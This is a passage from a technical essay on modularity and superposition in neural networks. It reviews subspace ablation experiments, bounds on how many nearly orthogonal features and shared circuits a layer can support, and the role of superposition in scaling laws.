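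Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 similar tasks. They divided each task into periods, such as seeing a stimulus or remembering it, and measured how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in each period. In networks whose activations could not be negative, many units varied in only a few periods. Tanh networks did not show this pattern, but the periods that resembled one another were the same in both kinds of network. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that tanh networks also contain clusters, but that these are not aligned with single units.

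Their explanation is that a network needs to keep patterns that could interfere at right angles to each other. Two patterns u and v are at right angles when

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … = 0

If no activation can be negative, every product in this sum must be zero, so the patterns can't share an active unit. Tanh units can be negative, which also allows pairs such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Training also penalised high activity, which discouraged unnecessary activity. This may not be the full explanation, because Yang and colleagues had found few clusters even with a version of tanh that turns negative values into zero.

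Driscoll and colleagues describe most of the clusters as implementing "dynamical motifs", recurring patterns of activity that each carry out one step of a task, such as holding a direction in memory. Tasks that needed the same step usually shared the motif. For example, switching off one cluster harmed only the tasks with a delayed response.

Networks nearly ten times larger also shared motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing. Sharing made learning faster. A network that had already learned the necessary motifs could learn a new task by adjusting only the input weights that specified which task to perform. It reused its motifs, much as the four-unit network reuses unit A.

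### Ablating directions instead of neurons

The proposal that tanh networks have hidden clusters still needed a causal test. Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks and compared two that have no computation in common. In the Anti task, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the DM1 task, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. They scored each unit's preference as

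FTV = (variance in Anti − variance in DM1) / (variance in Anti + variance in DM1)

A score above 0.5 or below −0.5 means that the unit's activity varies more than three times as much in one task as in the other. In a network with softplus, a smooth function whose output is always positive, 74 per cent of units had such scores, compared with 30 per cent in a tanh network.

Next they trained Q, together with a simple linear readout from each of the first two blocks, so that z_A could reproduce the correct outputs for one task and z_B those for the other. They then removed one block at every time step while the network performed new trials. Their double dissociation index is

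DDI = (smaller of the two intended losses) − (larger of the two unintended losses)

with negative results counted as zero. Suppose removing A's block costs 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, while removing B's block costs 50 on B and 5 on A. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The results for Anti and DM1 were:

| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
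| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit-level scores come from sorting units by FTV. Training Q to find a better reordering raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The softplus network is therefore modular at every level, while the tanh network is clearly modular only when directions can combine multiple units. This supports the proposal by Driscoll and colleagues.

The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. The 0.47 is the best result across all the block sizes and condition-number limits that Saha and colleagues tried, so it is probably higher than a typical result. The softplus score also falls slightly from the orthogonal to the linear level, even though the linear level allows every rotation, so the training procedure evidently doesn't always find the Q with the highest index.

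The index also depends on which tasks are compared. Saha and colleagues compared DM1 with a version that adds a delay between the two stimuli, and with a version that adds a cue telling the network which set of stimuli to ignore. Even with the best linear setting, the index for these pairs was at most about 0.05 in the softplus network and nearly zero in the tanh network. This makes sense because all three tasks need the same comparison, so removing it should harm them all. The high scores therefore apply to a pair of tasks chosen for having nothing in common, and most pairs in a realistic network may fall in between.

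### Motion, colour and mixed selectivity

The same problem arose in a well-known experiment on monkeys, which saw moving coloured dots and had to report either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) notes that recordings from the prefrontal cortex showed highly mixed selectivity and no apparent modular structure. Mixed selectivity means a single neuron responds to a combination of variables, here motion, colour and the cue.

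The task does not require neurons to specialise or to mix. The same review describes networks trained in two ways on a similar task. If the output weights start out large, training changes little else, and the units keep their random mixtures. With the other training method, separate groups of units become active for the two cues.

Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks on the task. Neither reordering the units nor rotating the axes gave an index much above zero, whatever the size of the blocks. At the linear level, blocks of 15 dimensions each gave an index of 0.28. The table shows the average accuracy after removing each part:

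| Part removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time. Unless an ablation makes the network do worse than guessing, accuracy can fall by only about 37 percentage points, and the index can't exceed 0.37. A score of 0.28 is therefore a strong double dissociation, although it is lower than the scores for Anti and DM1.

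The last row shows that the two subspaces are only part of the mechanism. Removing the activity outside them harmed both functions by about the same amount, so that activity contains something both functions use, or a backup for each. The index does not measure how large this shared part is.

Saha and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which finds one direction that best predicts the strength of the motion and another that best predicts the colour. Each direction accounted for about three quarters of the variation in what it predicted, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network hardly depended on them. Galactica may also depend little on the outputs that tracked subjects.

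### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to pretrained models, beginning with Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer. They combined 800 photographs with 800 painting styles to make 640,000 training images. They trained Q so that one block had similar values for images of the same scene and another had similar values for images in the same style. For language models, they used paraphrases to define shared meaning and sentences with the same grammatical template to define shared syntax.

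The test was retrieval, not ablation. For each new image, they looked for the images whose values in a given block were most similar, and checked whether these matched in content or style. For each new sentence, they tested whether the syntax block could pick out one sentence with the same template among 70 paraphrases, and whether the meaning block could pick out one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same template. They scored each block as

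selectivity = (matches in the intended block − matches in the other block) / (matches in the intended block)

A score of 0 means that both blocks find the property equally well, and 1 means that only the intended block finds it. The table uses the single nearest neighbour, with the first two columns for Swin-Base and the last two for the language model GPT-2 XL:

| Level | Content | Style | Syntax | Meaning |
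|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

These two models have almost no separation at the unit level. The smaller language model Pythia-410M has some, with a score of 0.33 for syntax, but its separation also improves greatly when Q can mix units.

The separation in Swin-Base is far from complete, even at the linear level. A content score of 0.31 means that the style block still found an image with the same content 69 per cent as often as the content block did. The blocks look more distinct over the 99 nearest neighbours, where the content block had five times as many content matches as the style block, and the style block had 16 times as many style matches as the content block.

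Other kinds of image model gave similar results, but the five ResNets did not. Their corresponding ratios all stayed below 1.3 even at the linear level (a ratio of 1 means no separation). Convolution alone doesn't explain this, because VGG and ConvNeXt models are also convolutional and separated well. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets store style in a form that a linear map can't easily isolate.

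The labels "syntax" and "meaning" may also overstate what the two blocks capture. As Saha and colleagues acknowledge, paraphrases often share words. Their ten published examples of one grammatical template also share the words "through", "their" and "when". Since they averaged each sentence's activations over all its tokens, the meaning block could rely partly on topic words and the syntax block on function words. The model's activity would still show a real separation, but not necessarily one between processing grammar and processing meaning.

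A larger limitation is that retrieval shows only what information a block contains. The single directions for motion and colour also contained the right information, but removing them hardly affected the network. The results for images and language therefore show that the models store two kinds of information separably, but not that they use them separately. Saha and colleagues propose testing this for images by removing the content subspace and checking whether the model loses object recognition but can still judge texture.

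### Could the training create the separation?

Saha and colleagues trained Q to separate the functions, so some of its apparent success might come from the method's flexibility. To check this, they made 100 random maps for each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, with the same stretching factors as the trained Q. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the trained maps. Training Q on shuffled answers gave an index of 0.01. In Swin-Base, random content and style labels also left the scores near chance.

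They also tried to separate two properties that are not independent. Using stylised images of handwritten digits, they trained one block to represent the exact content of each image and another to represent which digit it showed. The content determines the digit, so a block that represents the content also represents the digit. The method failed to separate the two, as it should, but it did separate content from style in the same images.

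These controls make it unlikely that a flexible map can produce a separation where none exists. They don't show that training the network created the separation, because content and style may already be partly separable in the image. A comparison with an untrained Swin-Base would help test whether training did.

The limit on the condition number was also loose. In a test of different block sizes for Swin-Base, some maps had condition numbers of around 10,000, so they stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. A later layer would need very precise weights to use such a separation, and small errors could obscure it. But Saha and colleagues found good separation across a wide range of condition numbers, so extreme stretching can't explain all of their results.

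Brain scans provide some independent support, because they were not used to train Q. Saha and colleagues used the two image blocks to predict fMRI responses in four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. The style block better predicted responses in early visual areas, which process features such as texture, while the content block better predicted responses in later areas involved in recognising objects. In language areas, the meaning block predicted responses better than the syntax block, but the original activations predicted them best.

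### What overlap between neurons can show

*Clustering units in neural networks* argues that finding separate subspaces often reduces to clustering single units by similarity, and cites a mathematical result by Palmer and Makeig in support. This holds when the subspaces line up with groups of units, as in the softplus network, but clustering units can't recover subspaces that don't. In the tanh network, the best reordering of units that Saha and colleagues found gave an index of only 0.08, while a rotation gave 0.37.

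High overlap between two sets of neurons, in a large language model or any other network, is weak evidence against modularity, and low overlap does not establish it. If the neurons for function A pass their output to a separate set for function B, the two sets share no neurons, but removing A's neurons also stops B. In both cases, the evidence has to come from an intervention, and the result can depend on whether the intervention targets neurons or directions.

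Related tasks often use overlapping subspaces. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analyses 20 recurrent networks trained on five kinds of choice. While receiving the cue for a task, the networks used largely overlapping subspaces for four of the tasks. The fifth task required memory because it presented the options one after another, and its subspace was nearly at right angles to the others.

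Something similar happens in the brain. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in monkeys that switched between three related tasks. The same subspaces represented relevant information in more than one task, and each task used them differently. Some overlap therefore remains even when we look at directions, but doing so helps distinguish tasks that share a signal from tasks whose separate signals pass through the same neurons.

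Nencka and colleagues' claim of "overlapping functional sub-networks" can therefore be accurate about a network's neurons but misleading about its functions. In the two-neuron example, functions A and B do not interfere with each other, even though their sub-networks overlap completely.

That overlap also doesn't provide extra capacity. The example has two functions on two neurons, and giving each function its own neuron would store just as much. More generally, no Q can produce more than D independent directions, because the sizes of its three blocks must add up to D, the number of units.

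This is the main difference from superposition in the interpretability sense, which requires more features than dimensions. If a third function with the direction (1, 0) were added to the two neurons, the three directions could no longer all be independent. Removing the component along (1, 1) would change the third function's pattern from (1, 0) to (½, −½), which lies entirely along B's direction, so a later layer could no longer tell the third function from B by direction alone.

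Superposition and modularity can still occur together. A content subspace with 100 dimensions could hold thousands of visual features in superposition and remain separable as a whole from a style subspace. Saha and colleagues point out that superposition concerns how features share dimensions, while modularity concerns whether an experimenter can disrupt one computation without disrupting another. A double dissociation between subspaces is therefore evidence of modular organisation, but it doesn't show how many features each subspace holds.

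## How many features overlapping activity can store

Overlap raises the number of things a layer can represent because units have far more combinations than members. Suppose a layer has 100 on/off units. If exactly one is on at a time, the layer has 100 possible states, and identifying one of them takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If exactly five are on, the number of states is

C(100, 5) = 75,287,520

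which is about 26 bits. Each unit belongs to 5 per cent of these patterns, so nearly four million items share it. This gain depends on only one item being present at a time.

### Two patterns at once

Suppose four items have the patterns {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The items {1, 2} and {3, 4} together switch on units 1 to 4, and so do {1, 3} and {2, 4}, so the activations can't show which pair is present. The red square and green circle posed the same problem in the four-unit network. This is the "superposition catastrophe", which the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg discussed in 1986. It would be severe in a layer that used all 75 million five-unit patterns, because ten active units could come from any of 126 pairs of items.

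Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, argue that this ambiguity explains why some neurons in the cortex respond very selectively. They trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once, and it learned selective units. In an example from the University of Bristol, the words RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY each have their own unit, so all three can be active without confusion. With one unit per word, however, 100 units can hold only 100 words.

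A middle course is to leave most of the combinations unused. Suppose 1,000 items are each assigned five of the layer's 100 units at random, and a detector for each item turns on whenever all five of that item's units are on. False detections average about 0.003 when two items are present, about 0.4 when five are present, and about nine when ten are present. The layer can therefore hold ten times as many items as it has units, provided that only a few are present together.

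A network does not necessarily learn a code that can represent two items at once. Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani, in *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition*, trained small networks to produce an output pattern for each of ten input patterns, then presented two inputs at once. The networks produced both outputs with an average accuracy of 36 per cent over 75 trials. They had 20 hidden units for ten items, enough to give each item its own, so a shortage of units can't explain the failure. Training had never included two items together, and nothing in it favoured a code that would keep two items distinguishable.

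### Nearly perpendicular directions

Units in a real network take graded values, so a feature can correspond to a direction in activation space instead of a set of units. A space of D dimensions can hold only D mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular.

The overlap between two directions a and b, each of length 1, is their dot product a·b, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. To find its typical size for random directions, turn the axes until a lies along the first one. The dot product is then just the first coordinate of b. The squares of b's D coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/D. The typical overlap is therefore

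1/√D

or about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions.

Large overlaps are also extremely rare. The probability that two random directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−Dε²/2). Among M directions there are about M²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is less than 1 as long as

M < e^(Dε²/4)

An average below 1 means that at least one choice of M directions has no such pair. The number of directions guaranteed to fit grows exponentially with D. With ε = 0.2, which allows angles between about 78 and 102 degrees, it is 22,000 in 1,000 dimensions and 485 million in 2,000.

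A cleverer arrangement can't remove the interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give a lower limit on the total squared overlap of M directions of length 1. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives an average of at least

(M − D) / (D(M − 1))

For 100,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the lowest possible average squared cosine similarity between pairs is 0.00099, while random directions average 0.001. Careful placement therefore hardly lowers the average, though it can still help particular features.

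### Why sparsity makes recovery possible

Suppose a layer's activation vector h is the sum of its active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength x. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of h with the feature's own direction aᵢ:

aᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ)

The sum over all the other active features is the interference. If k features are active at strength 1, it has about k random terms of typical size 1/√D, some positive and some negative, so the sum's typical size is √(k/D).

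If 100,000 features share 1,000 dimensions, and a feature counts as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, the number of false readings depends on how many features are active. With ten active, interference is typically 0.1. A false reading requires interference five times as large, so there are only about 0.03 false readings on average across all 100,000 features. With 100 active, interference is typically 0.32, and about 5,700 absent features appear to be present.

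A more elaborate decoder can do better. Compressed sensing studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the list is zero. The D activations give D equations for M unknown strengths, so infinitely many lists fit. But if two different lists, each with at most k nonzero entries, gave the same activations, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and produce no activation. If no 2k directions can cancel in this way, only one list with k or fewer nonzero entries fits. The patterns {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4} don't meet this condition for k = 2, because the first two add up to the same activations as the last two.

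Basis pursuit identifies the active features by choosing, among all the lists of feature strengths that fit the observed activity, the one with the smallest total strength. With suitable feature directions, it recovers every list of k active features exactly, and the width required grows only as k log(M/k), where M is the total number of features.

The next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums, so it can't run basis pursuit in one step. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out the width needed for one fixed weighted sum per feature to read its strength to within ε, for every possible combination of k active features. If each pair of features overlaps by at most ε/k, then k features together cause an error of at most ε. Random overlaps at width D are about 1/√D, so keeping all pairs of M features within that limit requires a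 width of roughly (k²/ε²) log M.

Garg and colleagues also proved that the layer needs a width close to k². This holds even if the layer reads a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it, and adding a bias and an activation function to each reading doesn't help much. The weighted sums limit the number of features active at once more severely than the total number of features, which can still grow exponentially with the width.

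Their guarantee covers the unluckiest combination of features, in which every overlap pushes the same reading the same way. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks instead for a high chance of success on any one combination, with random directions. Positive and negative interference then mostly cancel, and without noise it is enough that

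D ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ)

where δ is the permitted chance that some reading is off by more than ε. The table applies this formula to 100,000 features, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, and compares it with the width at which random directions can meet the stricter requirement:

| Features active at once | Width for a typical combination | Width for every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,300 | 18,000 |
| 100 | 13,000 | 1.8 million |

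These widths are sufficient but not necessary. In simulations with up to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, Vompa found that a closely related approximation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

The typical case is probably more relevant to a language model, which doesn't have to handle every conceivable combination equally well. But the calculation assumes that the directions are unrelated to which features occur together, and training can violate this assumption in ways that help or hurt. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions and strengthen each other's readings. But the same arrangement may make "Christmas in July" harder to represent.

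### The toy model of 2022

These results show that good codes exist, not that training finds them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration that it can. Their network receives a list of features x, squeezes it into a smaller number of units and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of offsets. ReLU is the activation function of the four-unit network, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

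L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

added up over all inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, this loss behaves like the sum of two parts:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand part shrinks as more features get a direction of length 1, and the right-hand part, which runs over pairs of different features, grows when their directions overlap. In this linear version, representing more features than there are units never helps, so training keeps the most important features and drops the rest.

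The ReLU makes it easier for features to share units because it removes negative interference. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two on/off features share a single unit, one with direction +1 and the other with −1. If only one is present, its sign identifies it. If both are present, they cancel, and the network wrongly outputs zero for both. When each feature is present independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². If the unit instead represents only one feature and the network always outputs zero for the other, the expected error is p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with a shared unit and 0.05 with a dedicated one.

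In this example, no weighted sum can explain more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe, a common test for whether a model represents something, would therefore score poorly on two features that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues tested how a network with two units represents five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The arrangement changed abruptly as sparsity increased, and whether a feature got its own dimension, a shared one or none also depended on its importance.

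They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. For two opposite directions of length 1, the result is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 units, the values clustered at a few fractions, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. The fractions add up to at most the number of units, so superposition divides the same number of dimensions among more features.

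Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly specific to their model, and later work supports this. Shi and colleagues report that correlated features can form clusters and rings instead.

Correlation also affected which features shared dimensions in the original toy model. Features that tended to occur together usually got perpendicular directions, and features that never occurred together got opposite ones, since their interference would rarely matter. If large models do the same, superposition should mostly combine features from unrelated contexts. Nencka and colleagues found the reverse in Galactica, where medical imaging and pathology shared the most outputs. That overlap looks more like reuse than superposition, although correlated features in the toy model also ended up side by side when the model lacked room to make them perpendicular.

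### Counting features in trained networks

In the toy model the researchers know the features because they chose them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to count features in networks where nobody knows them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculated pᵢ, the share of the total activation strength that belongs to item i of its dictionary. Their estimate of the number of features is

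F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If 1,000 features have equal shares of the total activation, the effective number of features, F, is 1,000. If one feature has nearly all the activation, F is close to 1. Dividing F by the number of units gives an estimate of the degree of superposition. In toy models with 20 features and five units, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value that Bereska and colleagues calculated from the weights.

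For one MLP layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, the paper gives 5,600 features in one place and about 10,000 in another. The layer has 512 dimensions, so this is about 11 to 20 features per dimension. Both figures are far above one, but the estimate depends on the autoencoder. On a small artificial task, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing, probably because the autoencoder split single features into ever finer ones.

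*F* suits cases where each feature needs its own direction that a weighted sum can read without interference. It is not a general minimum for the number of units. Eight equally common items that never occur together give *F* = 8, but three on/off units can distinguish them all because they have eight states.

Two other networks in the same study, one that reversed a sequence and one that sorted it, show what happens without sparsity. When Bereska and colleagues forced their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions, the estimate never exceeded one feature per dimension. The reversal network could shrink from 45 dimensions to about 12, but below that its performance deteriorated and eventually collapsed. The researchers suggest that these tasks use most of their features on every input, so interference would be constant. They didn't vary the sparsity to check this, but the result matches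 the theory's prediction.

Because the count depends on the dictionary, it is unclear whether a network has a definite number of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which it does. Suppose every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary, and the inputs cover every combination of features. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every vector exactly must then use at least 2K directions for some vectors. The true dictionary would therefore be identifiable by a sharp jump in the number of directions needed when the dictionary gets any smaller. Real text doesn't contain every combination, and sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations only approximately, so the theorem doesn't determine the number of features in any particular model.

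### Superposition and the benefit of width

Larger language models make better predictions, and their loss falls along a fairly regular curve called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition explains much of this curve. (Liu, Liu and Gore are not the group that applied ICA to language models.)

In one version of the 2022 toy model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^α. Changing how strongly training shrinks the weights makes the same network use more or less superposition. With little superposition, only the most common features have a code, and the loss comes from the features left out and falls with width D roughly as 1/D^(α−1). With strong superposition, nearly every feature has a code, and the loss comes from interference between them. The squared overlaps between codes are about 1/D, so the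 loss also falls as 1/D unless the frequencies are very unequal.

If α is 1.2, doubling the width should reduce the loss by about 13 per cent with little superposition and by half with strong superposition. The networks with more superposition also had lower loss at equal width.

To test this on real models, Liu, Liu and Gore treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, whose direction is the row of the model's final matrix that scores it as the next token. In four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), the average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/D, where D is the model's width. They also split the loss into a part that depends on width and a part that doesn't, which includes the unpredictability of language itself. The width-dependent part fell as 1/D^0.91, with an error of ±0.04 in the exponent. For Chinchilla, a family of models from an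 earlier study of scaling, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

The exponents are close to 1, as the theory predicts, but the overlap measurement is weak support because random directions would also have squared overlaps of 1/D. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also can't all have perpendicular directions in a few thousand dimensions, so this part of the model must be in superposition whatever its internal layers do.

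The loss measurement has a different problem, because wider models also have more layers. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that their explanation holds only if the loss due to the transformer layers falls at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is still unresolved and propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature frequencies change. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the idea from width to training time, but again in a toy model.

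### Features, simultaneous features and bits

An increase in the number of features is not an increase in the amount of information. If each of D activations lies between −R and R, and a later layer can distinguish only values at least δ apart, the number of distinguishable vectors is at most

(1 + 2R/δ)^D

With R = 1 and δ = 0.5, each activation has five distinguishable values, or about 2.3 bits. Only more units, a larger range or less noise can raise the layer's capacity, so rearranging the features doesn't help. Interference and noise add up in every reading, as Vompa points out, so a layer close to its interference limit can tolerate little noise.

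The example of 100,000 features with ten active at once shows how far apart the quantities can be. It needed about 1,345 dimensions. The table compares it with a layer of the same width that gives each feature its own unit, counting only whether each feature is present or absent:

| | One unit per feature | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a code | 1,345 | 100,000 |
| Features active at once | up to 1,345 | about 10 |
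| Bits carried | up to 1,345 | about 144 |

There are about 2.8 × 10⁴³ ways to choose ten features from 100,000, so specifying one choice takes about 144 bits. Superposition has multiplied the number of features by 74 but cut the information per vector to roughly a tenth. This can still be very useful for a language model, because a text about fossils needs few of the features that a text about tax law needs, and a model with one unit per feature could not represent most of the 100,000 features.

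Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how many bits a language model can extract from one vector. They put an adjustable vector in front of the model's input, kept the model fixed, and tuned the vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. They calculated the information in the vector as how many fewer bits the model needed to specify the text with the vector than without it.

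For Llama-3.2-1B, the vector has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, which sets a theoretical limit of 32,768 bits. The measured gain on passages from books was about 2,120 bits, roughly one bit per dimension and 6 per cent of that limit. Llama-3.1-8B gained about 4,870 bits and could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens. With random words, the same models reproduced much shorter texts but gained about as many bits, so the limit is on the amount of information rather than the number of tokens.

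The limit also depends on the model that reads the vector. Pythia-1.4B's vectors are as wide as Llama-3.2-1B's, but it gained only about 790 bits from them. Kuratov and colleagues optimised these vectors separately for each text, so the results show how much a model can read from a vector, not how much its own activations normally carry.

The claim of "a significant increase of potential information encoding" is therefore correct for the number of features with a code, but not for the number of bits. Nencka and colleagues measured neither in Galactica. A layer with one unit per feature could produce the same overlapping sets of outputs as a layer in heavy superposition. The gain in features applies only to storage, because computing with superposed features has tighter limits.

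## How many circuits can share one set of neurons

The storage figures don't apply to circuits, because interference between circuits that share neurons passes from each layer to the next. If the superposed "modules" that Nencka and colleagues describe are circuits, their claim depends on how many circuits can run on the same neurons.

In 2024 Bushnaq and Mendel proposed a way to fit many small networks into one large one. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) lists their proposal among the theoretical models of computation in superposition. They miscalculated how errors build up over several layers, but a corrected construction from 2025 comes closest to an exact statement of the claim that many circuits can share one set of neurons.

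### Fitting small networks into a large one

Suppose there are T circuits, each a small network with d neurons per layer. If aₜ is the list of activations of circuit t in one layer, its activations in the next layer are

aₜ′ = ReLU(wₜaₜ)

where wₜ is the circuit's own d × d matrix of weights. The large network has the same number of layers and D neurons in each. D is smaller than Td, so the circuits can't all have neurons of their own. Only z of the circuits are active on any one input.

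Two matrices connect each circuit to the large network. The embedding matrix Eₜ copies each of the circuit's neurons onto S neurons of the large network, and the unembedding matrix Uₜ recovers each value by averaging its S copies. The weights of the large network are

W = Σ EₜwₜUₜ

added up over all T circuits. Reading from right to left, each term averages the copies of a circuit's old values, applies the circuit's own weights, and copies the results onto the neurons that the circuit uses in the next layer.

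The copies protect against interference. If S is 4 and a circuit neuron has the value 2, four neurons of the large network each hold 2. When another circuit adds 1 to one of them, the average rises only to 2.25.

This protection fails if two circuits overlap on many copies, so the construction controls which neurons they share. It divides each layer into d blocks and puts the first neuron of every circuit in the first block, the second in the second, and so on, so neurons of the same circuit never interfere with one another. Within a block, two circuits may share at most one neuron. The allocation also changes from layer to layer, so that a circuit doesn't keep sharing neurons with the same circuits.

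The error calculation needs four assumptions:

- Few circuits are active at once, with z much smaller than D/d.
- All the neurons of an inactive circuit have the value 0.
- A small disturbance to an inactive circuit leaves its neurons at 0 in the next layer.
- The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, so their errors partly cancel instead of all pushing the same way.

The construction also assumes that a circuit active at the start stays active to the end. This is convenient but not very realistic, since the circuits a language model needs in a late layer probably depend on what earlier layers have computed.

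### How errors reach inactive circuits and return

Take a signal of size 1 in a single active circuit. An inactive circuit that shares a neuron with it picks up a false value, which averaging reduces to 1/S. The chance that two circuits share a neuron in a given block is about S²d/D. The mean squared error is therefore

(S²d/D) × (1/S²) = d/D

and the number of copies cancels out. With z active circuits, the typical error in an inactive one is √(zd/D).

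This error would be harmless if it stayed where it was. But the weights of an inactive circuit remain part of W, even when its activations are zero or nearly so. In the next layer the false values pass through those weights and spill back into the active circuits. A single inactive circuit contributes only its own error times about √(d/D). Nearly all T circuits are inactive, however, and T contributions with random signs add up to about √T times one of them:

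√T × √(d/D) × √(zd/D) = √(zTd²/D²)

From the second layer on, this is the main error in the active circuits. It accumulates across layers, growing roughly as √(l − 1) with layer number l. A toy model with a single computing layer doesn't have this error, which limits what we can learn from it about deeper networks.

Errors could also pass between inactive circuits. If nothing stopped them, each layer would multiply these errors by √(Td/D), which is greater than 1 whenever there are more circuits than would fit without sharing neurons. ReLU stops most of them. When every circuit that uses a neuron is inactive, the neuron's input stays at or below zero, so ReLU outputs exactly zero. Noise gets through only at neurons that an active circuit has switched on, so each circuit should use only a small fraction of the neurons.

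### A network with 8,192 neurons per layer

Suppose D is 8,192 and d is 8. If each circuit had its own neurons, 1,024 circuits would fit without any interference. Now suppose there are ten times as many, so T is 10,240.

No two of the 1,024 neurons in a block may appear together in more than one circuit, which limits the number of copies, S. Each circuit uses S(S − 1)/2 pairs of neurons, so S can be at most 10. With ten copies, each neuron would serve 100 circuits. The known allocation method doesn't quite reach this maximum, but the typical error doesn't depend on S.

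The table gives errors relative to a signal of size 1 and omits constant factors. The worst case is the largest error to expect in any active circuit, whichever circuits are active.

| Active circuits | Typical error, inactive circuits | Typical error, active circuits | Worst case, active circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

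The formula √(z²Td² log T / D²) gives the worst-case error. This error rises faster with z than the typical error does because the number of possible combinations grows roughly as Tᶻ, and with so many combinations, some are bound to have unusually large errors.

The large network could probably work with one active circuit. With four, the typical error is still tolerable, but the worst-case error is larger than the signal. Bringing the worst-case error back to 0.30 would mean cutting T to about 870, fewer than the 1,024 circuits that fit without sharing. So in this example, sharing has no benefit with four simultaneous circuits if every combination has to keep its error within 0.30.

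Requiring the worst error to stay below the signal gives the general bound. Up to logarithmic factors,

T < D² / (z²d²)

For one active circuit, the right-hand side is about 1.05 million, but the factor log T lowers the limit to about 92,000.

The limit is much higher if the layer only has to store sets of eight features to be read later. The estimate is then e^(D/(8zd))/d, or about ten trillion sets with four in use at once. Doubling the width would roughly square the number of stored sets but only roughly quadruple the number of circuits.

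### A limit on weights instead of neurons

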